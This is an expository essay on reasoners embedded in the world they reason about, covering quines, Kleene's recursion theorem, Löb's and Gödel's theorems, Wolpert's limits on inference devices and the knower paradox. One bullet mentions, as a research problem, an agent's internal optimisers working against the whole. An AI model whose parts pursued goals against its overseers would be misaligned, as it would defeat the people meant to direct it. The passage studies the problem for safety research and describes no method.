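# Reasoners inside the world they reason about: self-reference, provability and knowledge

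## What changes when a reasoner is part of what it reasons about

An embedded reasoner is a reasoning algorithm that is part of the system it reasons about. Examples include a robot that plans its own repairs and a program that searches for proofs about its own output. In the standard mathematics of inference and choice, the reasoner is outside the system it reasons about, and some well-known results no longer hold when the reasoner is part of that system.

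Two programs show the difference. In both cases, a prover searches the proofs of some formal theory of arithmetic, up to a fixed length, and reports whether any of them proves a given statement. The first program is a sorting routine, and the statement is that it puts a certain list in order. The routine behaves the same way whether the prover succeeds, fails or never runs. The second program, D, runs the prover on the statement "D prints 0", then prints 1 if the prover reports a proof and 0 if it does not. If the prover found a proof, D would print 1 and the theory would have proved a falsehood. So if everything the theory proves is true, the prover finds no proof and D prints 0. A prover with a higher length limit could prove that D prints 0 by tracing D's run step by step, but the prover inside D cannot, and D prints 0 partly because that prover fails.

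### Dualistic and embedded agents

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) used two characters to contrast a reasoner outside its world with one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own mind. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he picks the presses that score best. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that environment, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she does not take.

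AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a good formal model of Alexei. It considers every computable environment, weights each by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of a program that generates it, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. Under some assumptions it does reasonably well in all of these environments. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, meaning that they are outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs.

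An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it consists of the same sort of parts as everything around it. These four marks are hard to pull apart. An environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, for instance, and then it is no longer obvious where the agent's output begins. Demski and Garrabrant use the marks to divide the field into four subproblems:

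- Decision theory asks how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is a fact it might deduce. In their five-and-ten problem, an agent that proves theorems about itself takes a five-dollar bill and leaves a ten.
- Embedded world-models asks how to model a world that does not fit inside the modeller, so that the true world is not among its hypotheses.
- Robust delegation asks how an agent can build, or turn into, a more capable successor that keeps its goals. One difficulty is the Löbian obstacle: an agent that acts on proofs cannot justify relying on a successor that uses the same or a stronger theory.
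- Subsystem alignment asks how to keep an agent's parts, including optimisers that it starts up by accident during a search, from working against the whole.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes the same starting point and describes Bayesian agents that predict their own behaviour together with that of the environment. Their beliefs about the two become coupled, so an agent's own action is evidence about what other agents will do. For a reasoner that works by proof, the coupling takes a logical form. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to that logic for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation where Demski and Garrabrant worked. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes him on why the institute's papers so often cite a 1955 theorem of the logician Martin Löb. He says the theorem shows in simple form the self-reference that appears once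 an algorithm counts its output as part of the universe.

### How a text can refer to itself

A program that contained its own full text would, it seems, have to be longer than itself. Quining, which takes its name from the philosopher W. V. Quine, avoids the regress. This line of Python prints itself exactly:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The part in quotation marks is a template with a gap at `%r`. The last instruction fills the gap with the template itself, quotation marks included, and prints the result. The line uses the same text both as something to quote and as instructions to follow.

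Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938 shows that a program can perform any computation on its own text, not just print it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states the theorem as follows. For every total computable function f on programs (total means that f always returns an answer), there is a program e that computes the same function as the program f(e). If f turns any text x into a program that prints x, then e is a quine. If f turns x into a program that looks for proofs about what x outputs, then e looks for proofs about its own output, as the program D does.

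The proof generalizes the construction of a quine. Let g(x) be a program that runs x on x's own text and then runs the output as a program. Let v be a program that computes f(g(x)) from x, and let e be g(v). Running e first runs v on its own text, which outputs f(g(v)) = f(e), and then runs f(e). So e does what f(e) does. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains that a programmer can therefore write a program as if its complete text were already available to it. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) observes that Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program well before anyone built a computer.

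Sentences of arithmetic can do the same, although they appear to be only about numbers. Kurt Gödel gave each symbol a number and coded a string of symbols as a product of prime powers. In the version in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the symbols 0 and = have the numbers 1 and 5, so the string "0=0" gets the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Properties of strings, such as being a well-formed sentence, so become properties of numbers, and arithmetic can express any such property that a program can check.

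The diagonal lemma then supplies self-reference. For every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that the theory proves "G if and only if A holds of the code of G". An English sentence built on the same plan makes the trick visible:

"Forms an unprovable sentence with its own quotation" forms an unprovable sentence with its own quotation.

The subject of the sentence above is a predicate in quotation marks. Joining the predicate to its own quotation produces that same sentence, so the sentence is true exactly when it is unprovable. It refers to itself without using a phrase like "this sentence".

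### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Let T be Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, or any stronger theory whose axioms a program can recognise. Checking a proof in T is mechanical work, so arithmetic has a formula for "y codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x". The provability predicate □φ abbreviates "there is a number that codes a proof of φ". It satisfies three derivability conditions, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first formulated and Löb simplified:

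- P1. If T proves A, then T proves □A. An actual proof has a definite code, and T can carry out the finite calculation that checks it.
- P2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, write one after the other, add B as a last line, and the result is a proof of B.
- P3. T proves □A → □□A. This is P1 as a theorem of T itself, and *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts the work of deriving it at about a dozen tedious pages.

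None of the three allows a step from □A to A. Most of what follows depends on whether T can ever take that step.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. T can express its own consistency as ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is some plain falsehood such as "0 is not equal to 0". Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, it cannot refute the false statement "PA is inconsistent", so adding that statement to PA as an axiom gives a theory that is consistent but unsound.

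Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□⊥. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by P1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, and so would be inconsistent. Given P1 to P3, T can reproduce this argument and prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and hence G, which would make it inconsistent.

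A proof of ¬□⊥ in T would have been no reason to trust T, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency. This limit matters more for what theories can prove about each other. Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories, such as the set theory in which most mathematics can be carried out, from a weak and uncontroversial base. If the strong theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker part of it can either.

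Alfred Tarski's theorem is about truth rather than provability. A truth predicate for T would be a formula W such that, for every sentence A, T proves "W holds of the code of A if and only if A". Given such a W, the diagonal lemma yields a sentence L for which T proves "L if and only if W does not hold of the code of L". T would then prove L ↔ ¬L, so a consistent T has no truth predicate.

*Self-reference and Logic* (Bolander, 2005) applies this result to artificial agents. Suppose an agent's model of the world is a set of sentences, including some about which sentences the model contains. If the agent believes its introspection is always correct, then for each sentence φ it believes "φ is in my model if and only if φ". This is Tarski's schema with "is in my model" in place of "is true", and it yields a contradiction when combined with ordinary arithmetic.

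Half of the schema arguably asks too much of Bolander's agent, since no sensible agent would believe that its model contains every truth. The other half, the principle that if I have established φ, then φ, looks far more reasonable. But Löb's theorem shows that, for provability, a consistent theory cannot have even this half.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence is equivalent, in T, to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H is provable if it is instead equivalent to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. Three years later Löb proved a more general result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. For any sentence A, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. Since T proves □H → H, it also proves H.

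The proof follows Curry's paradox, an old fallacious argument. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its first half, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced "true" with "provable". Assume that T proves □A → A. Then each line below is a theorem of T.

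1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → A), from line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □S → □(□S → A), from line 3 by P2.
5. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 4 by P2.
6. □S → □□S, by P3.
7. □S → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □A → A, by assumption.
9. □S → A, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □S, from line 10 by P1.
12. A, from lines 9 and 11.

Up to line 7, the argument works for any sentence A. Line 8 is the only one that uses the assumption that T proves "if A is provable, then A". With that assumption, the sentence S gives a proof of A in T. Curry's argument has no such line, because going from "this sentence is true" to the sentence itself needs no extra assumption.

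The reflection principle for a theory T is the schema □φ → φ for every sentence φ, which expresses the claim that everything T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance only if it already proves φ, in which case the instance follows trivially from φ. A theory that proved every instance would therefore prove every sentence. Gödel's second theorem is the case φ = ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥ is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proved it, T would also prove ⊥.

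A theory T whose theorems are all true can still fail to prove "if φ has a proof, then φ". Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* traces this to the words "has a proof". The formula □φ means that some number codes a proof of φ. But the axioms of arithmetic also hold in structures with extra, "nonstandard" numbers, and such a number can serve as the code of a proof with infinitely many steps. A nonstandard proof of φ does not guarantee φ, and T cannot rule it out.

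LessWrong's *Löb's theorem and computer programs* restates this in terms of a program, ProofSeeker(X), which tries one candidate proof of X after another and halts when it finds a valid one. The reflection principle becomes "if ProofSeeker(X) halts, then X is true", and the theory can prove this only for those X on which ProofSeeker does halt. Once the search has found a proof of X, a reasoner can still conclude X, but it has no general guarantee in advance that the proofs it has not yet seen will have true conclusions. One can add the reflection principle for T to T as a set of new axioms, and the enlarged theory is sound if T is. But the enlarged theory has its own provability predicate, and it cannot prove every instance of the reflection principle for that predicate.

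*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that some reasoners can accept that a particular falsehood does not follow from their beliefs only if it does follow. Suppose that a program decides which mathematical sentences a reasoner accepts as basic, and that the reasoner has the program's text. The formula "follows from my beliefs by the axioms of PA" then satisfies P1 to P3. If the reasoner accepts that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from its beliefs, it is committed to the weaker claim "if 1 + 1 = 3 follows from my beliefs, then 1 + 1 = 3", and so, by Löb's theorem, to 1 + 1 = 3.

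### Two common misreadings

The proofs of these theorems depend on a system's ability to describe itself, although people sometimes take the theorems to mean that no system can. Arithmetic can describe its own sentences and proofs in full detail, which is what makes Gödel's G possible. PA can even prove the second incompleteness theorem about itself, in the form "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove that PA is consistent". Programs can also have access to their own complete text. But a consistent theory of this strength cannot define truth for its own language. Self-reference is not harmful in itself, since Henkin's H refers to itself and is a theorem. Bolander reports that Donald Perlis and Solomon Feferman independently found that the schema "φ is true if and only if φ" can be added to any consistent theory without contradiction if it covers only sentences in which "true" never stands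 under a negation, which is still a large class.

It is also a misreading to think that incompleteness stops a reasoner from simulating itself, or a universe from containing a simulation of itself. Faizal and colleagues (2025) make a recent argument of this kind in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They divide physics into a computable part and a non-algorithmic layer that contains a truth predicate. They argue that an algorithm can reproduce only the computable part, so the universe cannot be a simulation. But they assume the non-algorithmic layer, and the incompleteness theorems do not show that physical events depend on it. Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that incompleteness restricts what one can know about a system, not what the system can do. A program can run a system's rules forward without proving anything about them. The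 program D runs and prints 0, even though the prover inside it never proves that D will.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a universe can simulate itself if a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can compute how the universe evolves, and if the universe can contain a physical computer with a Turing machine's power. The simulator has to simulate everything in the universe, including the computer it runs on, and Kleene's recursion theorem supplies a program that does this by quining. Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can answer, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what a program computes. As a result, many general questions about which universes simulate which are undecidable, although this does not prevent a universe from running a simulation.

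Wolpert's lemma concerns mathematical possibility, and it assumes a computer whose memory can grow by any finite amount. An agent with a fixed memory is still too small to hold an accurate, detailed model of the world around it, as Demski and Garrabrant stress. Löb's theorem does forbid one kind of self-simulation. The paper *Löb's Theorem*, which formalises versions of the result in the programming language Agda, points out that a total language, one in which every program halts, cannot have an interpreter for itself if Löb's theorem holds in it. In such a language programs also serve as proofs, and a self-interpreter would turn the code of any proof of A into a proof of A, which is the reflection principle again. Ordinary programming languages avoid this restriction because they allow programs that run forever.

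Even where self-simulation works, it is too slow to predict the future. Anyone inside Wolpert's universe watching the simulation would see it fall behind the original and show events only after they had happened.

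## Predicting a universe from inside it: Wolpert's inference devices

A simulation runs too slowly to forecast the universe that contains it, but Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved other limits that hold for a predictor of any speed, in any universe. The proofs rest on the fact that the predictor's answer is itself a fact about the universe, and they don't depend on formal logic, computers or any particular physics.

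### Histories, set-ups and conclusions

Let U be a set of possible histories, each of which specifies the whole universe across all time. The laws of physics only determine which histories belong to U. A physical quantity is a function Γ on U that takes at least two values. The sky over Greenwich at noon, for example, is cloudy in some histories and clear in others.

An agent that observes, predicts or remembers something first prepares to answer a question, perhaps by pointing a telescope or loading a program, and then gives an answer. The preparation and the answer are both events in the universe, so the history determines them. Wolpert therefore defines an inference device as a pair (X, Y) of functions on U. The set-up function X gives the device's configuration, which usually includes the question it must answer. The conclusion function Y gives the answer, yes or no, and each answer must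 occur in at least one history.

A device weakly infers Γ if, for every value γ of Γ, there is a set-up x such that in every history with X = x the device answers yes exactly when Γ = γ. A user can therefore pick any question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?" and find a set-up that guarantees a correct answer.

The universe below has eight histories and two devices. Bob answers a question about the sky, and Alice answers a question about Bob's answer.

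| History | Sky | Bob's question | Bob's answer | Alice's question | Alice's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cloudy | Cloudy? | yes | Will Bob say yes? | yes |
| 2 | cloudy | Cloudy? | yes | Will Bob say no? | no |
| 3 | cloudy | Clear? | no | Will Bob say yes? | no |
| 4 | cloudy | Clear? | no | Will Bob say no? | yes |
| 5 | clear | Cloudy? | no | Will Bob say yes? | no |
| 6 | clear | Cloudy? | no | Will Bob say no? | yes |
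| 7 | clear | Clear? | yes | Will Bob say yes? | yes |
| 8 | clear | Clear? | yes | Will Bob say no? | no |

Bob weakly infers the sky, because he answers each of his two questions correctly in all four histories where he has that question. Alice weakly infers Bob's answer in the same way, but she does not infer the sky. When she correctly says that Bob will say yes, the sky may be cloudy (history 1) or clear (history 7), depending on his question. So a device can infer another device's answer without inferring what that other device infers.

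### Two impossibility proofs

No device can weakly infer its own conclusion. One possible value of the conclusion is "no", so the device would need a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?". With that set-up, it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible in any history. All eight of Bob's answers in the table are wrong when read as replies to this question.

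The second proof shows that two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every set-up of one occurs together with every set-up of the other in some history. Suppose Alice and Bob are distinguishable and can each infer the other. Alice would have a set-up with which her answer always equals Bob's, since she can answer "Will Bob say yes?". Bob would have a set-up with which his answer is always the opposite of Alice's, since he can answer "Will Alice say no?". Because they are distinguishable, some history contains both set-ups, and in it their answers would have to be both equal and opposite.

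In the table, Alice infers Bob, so Bob cannot infer Alice. When his question is "Cloudy?", his answer matches hers in histories 1 and 5 but differs in histories 2 and 6. When his question is "Clear?", his answer again matches hers in some histories and differs in others. Neither set-up gives him a reliable answer to any question about her.

Devices that are not independent can infer each other. If all the answers in the table stay the same but Bob's set-up is a copy of Alice's, one shared set-up guarantees equal answers and the other guarantees opposite answers. Each device needs only these two guarantees to infer the other.

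Three devices can infer one another in a circle while every pair of them is independent. Suppose Alice infers Bob, Bob infers Carol and Carol infers Alice. When a device is set to "same", its answer equals that of the device it infers, and when it is set to "opposite", the two answers differ. Eight histories are enough if the number of devices set to "opposite" is always zero or two, so that any two set-ups determine the third. If all three set-ups could vary freely, some history would have exactly one device set to "opposite", and Alice's answer would have to differ from itself.

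### Strong inference and the monotheism theorem

Alice can tell what Bob will answer, but she can't choose which question he gets. Strong inference adds that ability. One device strongly infers another if, for every set-up of the second device and each of the two questions about its answer, the first device has a set-up that guarantees both that the second device has the chosen set-up and that the first answers the question correctly. Wolpert modelled this definition on the universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other machine on any input.

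If Alice's set-up also fixes Bob's question, she has four set-ups with two histories each, and she strongly infers Bob. She can then also infer the sky, by giving Bob the question "Cloudy?" and answering "Will Bob say yes?". In general, a device that strongly infers another weakly infers everything the other weakly infers.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, and here the proof does not need independence. If Bob strongly infers Alice, then for any set-up *a* of hers, he has a set-up *b* that guarantees that she has set-up *a* and that his answer is the opposite of hers. If Alice also strongly infers Bob, she has a set-up that guarantees that he has set-up *b* and that her answer equals his. In a history where she has that set-up, their answers would again be both equal and opposite.

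Wolpert, "somewhat tongue in cheek", combines the results about pairs of devices into a "monotheism theorem". It applies to a set of histories together with a chosen list of devices and quantities, and it has two parts:

- At most one device on the list can weakly infer all the others while its set-up is independent of theirs. Wolpert reads this independence as a limited kind of free will.
- At most one device can be universal, which means that it strongly infers every other device on the list and weakly infers every quantity on it. This part holds with or without independence.

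The theorem does not show that any such device exists. If the list includes every quantity on U, no device is universal, because none can infer its own conclusion.

To strongly infer another device, a device needs at least two set-ups for each of the other's set-ups, one per question. So a device with finitely many set-ups cannot strongly infer a copy of itself. Wolpert counts the same computer at a later time as a copy, and concludes that a physical device can be universal at only one moment and must have infinitely many set-ups to be universal at all.

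### An account of knowledge

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) builds a definition of knowledge on weak inference. Weak inference alone is too lenient to count as knowledge, because a device could weakly infer the colour of the sky without ever being able to identify it. For each colour, the device could have a set-up that occurs only when the sky is some other colour, so that "no" is always correct.

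Let W be a set of histories, such as those in which the sky is cloudy. A device knows that Γ = γ over W if there is a way to assign a set-up to each question about Γ so that:

- with the assigned set-up, the device answers the question correctly in every history, inside W or outside it;
- W contains histories with the set-up for "Is Γ equal to γ?", and in all of them the answer is yes;
- for every other value, W contains histories with the set-up for that value's question, and in all of them the answer is no.

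Over histories 1 to 4, Bob knows in this sense that the sky is cloudy. He says yes to "Cloudy?" and no to "Clear?", and he would also have been right under a clear sky.

Standard epistemic logic, the formal theory of knowledge, defines knowledge without mentioning questions. In the version that Wolpert takes from the economist Robert Aumann, each history comes with a set of histories that the agent considers possible, and the agent knows whatever holds in all of them. The agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. For example, someone who learns the product of two huge primes counts as knowing both primes. A rock on the moon can also count as knowing whether it is in sunlight, if its set of possible histories depends on its temperature.

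Wolpert's definition has neither result. The rock answers no questions. Wolpert shows how omniscience fails with a thermometer that can check whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees. When it is, the thermometer counts as knowing that, but it need not count as knowing that the temperature is above freezing. Its set-up for "Is it ten degrees?" gives the answer no at both five degrees and minus five, and it may have no other set-up that distinguishes the two.

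Some of the usual rules of knowledge still hold. Factivity, the principle that whatever is known is true, holds whenever Γ has a single value throughout W. Wolpert also allows Γ to vary within W, to cover devices that control the quantity they report. Such a device can know, over the same W, both that Γ has one value and that it has another. Under Wolpert's formal definition of knowing that one knows, a device that knows an event also knows that it knows it. But a device that knows A and knows that A implies B may not know B, although B will be true.

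Avoiding omniscience this way has a drawback. The thermometer lacks a setting, not the time or computing power to draw conclusions. Someone who reads "ten degrees" off it can work out at once that water will not freeze, and Wolpert has to distinguish this reasoning from physical knowledge. A device may even know "A and B" without knowing A. Wolpert accepts that the definition departs from ordinary usage and presents it as a strengthened form of inference. It describes which questions a device can reliably answer more than what a reasoner has concluded.

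Both impossibility proofs carry over to knowledge. For every device, there is a quantity whose value it does not know over any set of histories. For any two independent devices, at least one never knows the other's conclusion.

### Devices that are usually right

Weak inference requires certainty, which leaves open whether two devices could each be right about the other almost all the time. Wolpert assigns probabilities to the histories and scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1. For each question, he takes the set-up with the best expected score, then averages these scores over the questions to get the accuracy. For a yes-or-no quantity, an accuracy of *a* corresponds to an average error rate of (1 − *a*)/2.

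Two independent devices can then infer each other with accuracies arbitrarily close to 1. Independence, as defined so far, requires only that every combination of set-ups occurs in some history, and the combinations that prevent perfect mutual inference can be extremely improbable.

A real bound requires more assumptions. If each device has two set-ups, uses each half of the time, and the two devices' choices are statistically independent, then the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4. Two equally good devices can therefore each reach an accuracy of at most 1/2, which is an average error rate of 25%. They reach this limit by answering one question about the other device perfectly and guessing on the second. If all eight histories are equally likely, Alice's accuracy about Bob is 1 and Bob's about Alice is 0.

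Wolpert compares the bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the likeness is only formal, since the framework has no measure of distance or time. The bound of 1/4 depends on an even split between set-ups. In Wolpert's general formula, the bound rises towards 1 when each device almost always uses the same set-up.

### What this means for Laplace's demon

In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force and every position in nature at one moment, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. Suppose this "demon" is part of a deterministic universe in which different states never evolve into the same state, and that it gives its answer at eleven o'clock. Let V be the set of states the universe can be in at noon if the demon answers yes at eleven. Now ask the demon beforehand, "Will the universe be outside V at noon?" If it answers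 yes, the universe will be in V. If it answers no, the universe will be outside V, so the demon is wrong in both cases.

The correct answer is always the one that the demon does not give. Unlimited computing power would not help, nor would a program that already contains the correct answer. Answering after noon would fail in the same way. A team of demons with an overseer to choose among them would also fail, because the team is a larger device with its own conclusion. This problem differs from that of an agent too small to model its world, since the demon can consider every possible history and still fail.

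Each device has a quantity that it cannot infer, but another device may infer it, as Alice infers Bob's answer. In any universe with at least three histories, every quantity has some possible device that infers it. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* reports that there are quantities no device in the universe can ascertain, which is a stronger claim than Wolpert proved.

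The same article quotes the physicist Philippe Binder's suggestion that physicists can hope for no more than a "theory of almost everything". But the demon may know all the laws of physics and still fail, so the limit applies to its answers about particular events, not to the laws it can discover. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects in Scientific American that it always seemed obvious that being part of the universe constrains one's predictions, and he doubts that Laplace would have disagreed. His objection is fair for the first proof, which uses a question that depends on the demon's own answer and doesn't rule out forecasting eclipses. The second proof is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a device cannot infer the conclusion of another, independent device that nobody designed to defeat it.

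### How much the proofs assume

Both proofs use a question together with its negation. If a device needed only one set-up with which its answer matched a yes-or-no quantity, every device would infer its own conclusion, and two lamps that always light up together would infer each other. Wolpert acknowledges that many of the results depend on requiring answers to every question, and defends the requirement by arguing that anyone who has really observed something can answer any yes-or-no question about it.

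That seems right for observers of the outside world. The demand is stricter when the question is about a device's own conclusion, because the device must give the correct answer through that same conclusion. Alice may be certain that she is about to say yes, and a second display on her desk may show it, but she still cannot correctly answer "Is your answer no?" The first theorem therefore limits what a device can report through one particular output, not everything that may be recorded inside it.

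Weak inference is otherwise a very loose requirement. A correct answer counts even if the device reaches it by accident or does not understand the question. This strengthens the impossibility results, which also hold for any stricter definition that includes weak inference, but it weakens the positive results, because the device that infers a given quantity may have a separate set-up for each history and answer no in all of them but one.

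Wolpert also stresses that the devices need no capacity for self-reference. Gödel's sentence requires a theory that can describe its own proofs, whereas an inference device is just two functions and need not contain a description of itself. The circularity comes from the choice of which quantity to ask about. The device's answer is a fact about the universe, so one can ask about it, and the demon's question mentions only a set of physical states.

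*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) applies the result to a predictor inside a quantum experiment. The predictor must say which bit the experiment will record, and the controller receives the forecast during the same run. If the controller records the opposite bit, every forecast is wrong. The paper attributes this to self-reference, not quantum indeterminacy. It uses "self-reference" in a different sense, for a loop that runs through the whole experiment, so the predictor still needs no model of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that an oracle that answers questions about probabilities can avoid a similar problem by tossing a coin. A coin does not help Wolpert's devices, because their answer is definite in each history, however it was produced.

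Devices that do represent their own question face a further limit. Wolpert calls a device self-aware if it has a third function that represents it as answering a particular question. Two self-aware devices with finitely many questions cannot both ask, for every question and answer of the other, "Are you considering this question and giving this answer?" Each question has two possible answers, so each device would need at least twice as many questions as the other. By the same count, a self-aware device with finitely many questions has too few to ask all such questions about itself.

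Wolpert also speculates that his results could apply to mathematics. Each history would be a string of symbols that encodes true statements, and a device would be a theorem-proving algorithm, possibly fallible, within that set. The results would then limit what such algorithms can infer about one another.

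## A machine that knows which machine it is

Wolpert's devices know a quantity when they can reliably answer questions about it. Most logicians who study knowledge instead describe an agent that knows a set of sentences, some of them about its own knowledge, and draws conclusions from them. This agent resembles a formal theory, with "the agent knows φ" in place of "the theory proves φ". But by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. For knowledge, the same principle seems to be part of what the word means, since nobody can know a falsehood, such as that Paris is in Spain. So an agent that understands what knowledge is should know that whatever it knows is true. In 1960 the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague derived a contradiction from this assumption.

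### The knower paradox

Let K(φ) mean that the agent knows φ, where K is a predicate that applies to the code of a sentence, as the provability predicate does. The paradox needs three assumptions:

- Factivity: K(φ) → φ.
- Knowledge of factivity: K(K(φ) → φ).
- Closure: the agent knows basic arithmetic and everything that follows logically from what it knows.

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that is equivalent, in arithmetic, to "the agent does not know S".

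1. S ↔ ¬K(S), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K(S) → S, by factivity.
3. K(S) → ¬K(S), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K(S), from line 3.
5. S, from lines 1 and 4.
6. K(K(S) → S), by knowledge of factivity.
7. K(S), by closure, because the agent knows lines 1 and 2, and S follows from them.

Line 7 contradicts line 4. The first five lines are harmless, since they show only that S is true and that this agent does not know it. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) notes that a different agent can know S without contradiction. The contradiction appears when the agent repeats the argument about itself, and line 2 is the only premise required beyond logic and arithmetic.

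Montague generalised the result in 1963. A theory that contains basic arithmetic and has a predicate K is inconsistent if it proves K(φ) → φ for every φ and proves K(φ) whenever it proves φ. The second condition, a rule called necessitation, leads directly from line 5 to line 7. The argument does not depend on K meaning "knows". Montague was mainly interested in necessity, and concluded that anyone who treats "necessarily" as a predicate of sentences must give up nearly all of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility.

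An agent can run into the same problem while doing ordinary work, even though S looks contrived. Bolander describes a robot that moves coloured blocks. Someone adds a striped block without telling the robot where it is, then asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should notice that it knows nothing about the striped block, and ask. It might express this as "I know no sentence about the striped block". But that sentence is itself about the striped block, if "about" means containing the block's name. If the robot knew the sentence, the sentence would be true, so the robot would know no sentence about the striped block, including this one.

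### Knowledge as an operator

Since the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's work in the 1960s, most logicians have treated K as a modal operator instead. An operator turns a sentence into a longer sentence, as "not" does. One can write Kφ or K¬Kφ for any particular sentence φ, but not K(x) with a variable x that ranges over sentences. The diagonal lemma needs the formula ¬K(x) to produce S, so line 1 is no longer available. Factivity, knowledge of factivity and closure are then consistent with one another.

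If knowledge is represented by an operator K, an agent cannot make general statements about what it or anyone else knows. One such statement is "Bill knows everything that Sue knows", which means that, for every x, if Sue knows x, then Bill knows x. In another of Bolander's examples, Bill and Sue are software agents that search the internet for information on cool jazz for a third agent, Ole. If Ole finds out that Bill has visited every site that Sue has, it should conclude that it needs to question only Bill and can give Sue a new task. This plan depends on Bill knowing everything that Sue knows, which Ole cannot express. An agent also cannot express the thought that some of its beliefs are false. A designer could add an operator for "knows at least as much as", but each new notion of this kind would need another operator with its own axioms.

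Operators also give no protection if self-reference enters in some other way, such as through another speaker. In *Languages with Self Reference II*, the computer scientist Donald Perlis argues that their apparent advantages then disappear.

### Reasoners on an island

In the logician Raymond Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, a visitor comes to an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the sentence "the native is a knight" and let B stand for "the visitor believes, now or later". If she accepts the island's rules, she believes k ↔ ¬Bk, which has the same form as line 1 of the knower paradox.

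Suppose the rules hold and the visitor never believes anything false. If the native were a knave, his statement would be false, so she would at some point believe he is a knight. Since her beliefs are true, he would then be a knight after all. So he is a knight, and she never believes it. There is no paradox, because she cannot follow this argument unless she knows that her beliefs are always true.

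Suppose instead that she believes she is always accurate. She can then follow the argument, and she concludes that he is a knight. From this she infers that his statement is true, and therefore that she does not believe he is a knight. This last conclusion is false, because she has just come to believe that he is one. Her belief that she is always accurate has led her into error, whether or not the rules of the island really hold.

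Smullyan grades reasoners by how much they know about their own reasoning. The table shows what happens to three of them if they believe the native's statement is true exactly when he is a knight.

| Reasoner | What it believes about itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: believes every tautology, and believes q whenever it believes p and "if p, then q" | It is always accurate | It believes something false |
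| Type 3: also believes that its beliefs are closed under this rule, and believes that it believes p whenever it believes p | It will never believe p and also believe that it does not believe p | It becomes inconsistent |
| Type 4: also believes "if I ever believe p, I will believe that I believe p", for every p | It is consistent | It becomes inconsistent |

The last row is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in another form. A type 4 visitor reasons: "If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will believe his statement that I don't believe it. I will also believe that I do believe it, so I will be inconsistent. But I am consistent, so I will never believe it. That is what he said, so he is a knight." She now believes that he is a knight and is aware of believing it, so she also concludes that his statement was false and that he is not a knight.

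A type 4 reasoner already knows that it is of type 4, so there is no need for a type 5. It can prove about itself anything that others can prove about all type 4 reasoners by propositional logic.

Believing in one's accuracy about a single sentence can also have consequences. In another of Smullyan's stories, a doctor tells a type 4 patient that a cure will work if she believes it will. She trusts him, but has no reason to think she will ever believe that the cure will work. Then a native tells her, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." She comes to believe that the cure will work, by the reasoning of Löb's theorem.

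A visitor can avoid all this by refusing to believe the rules of the island. This way out is not available for a theory of arithmetic, because the theory proves that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement that the sentence is unprovable.

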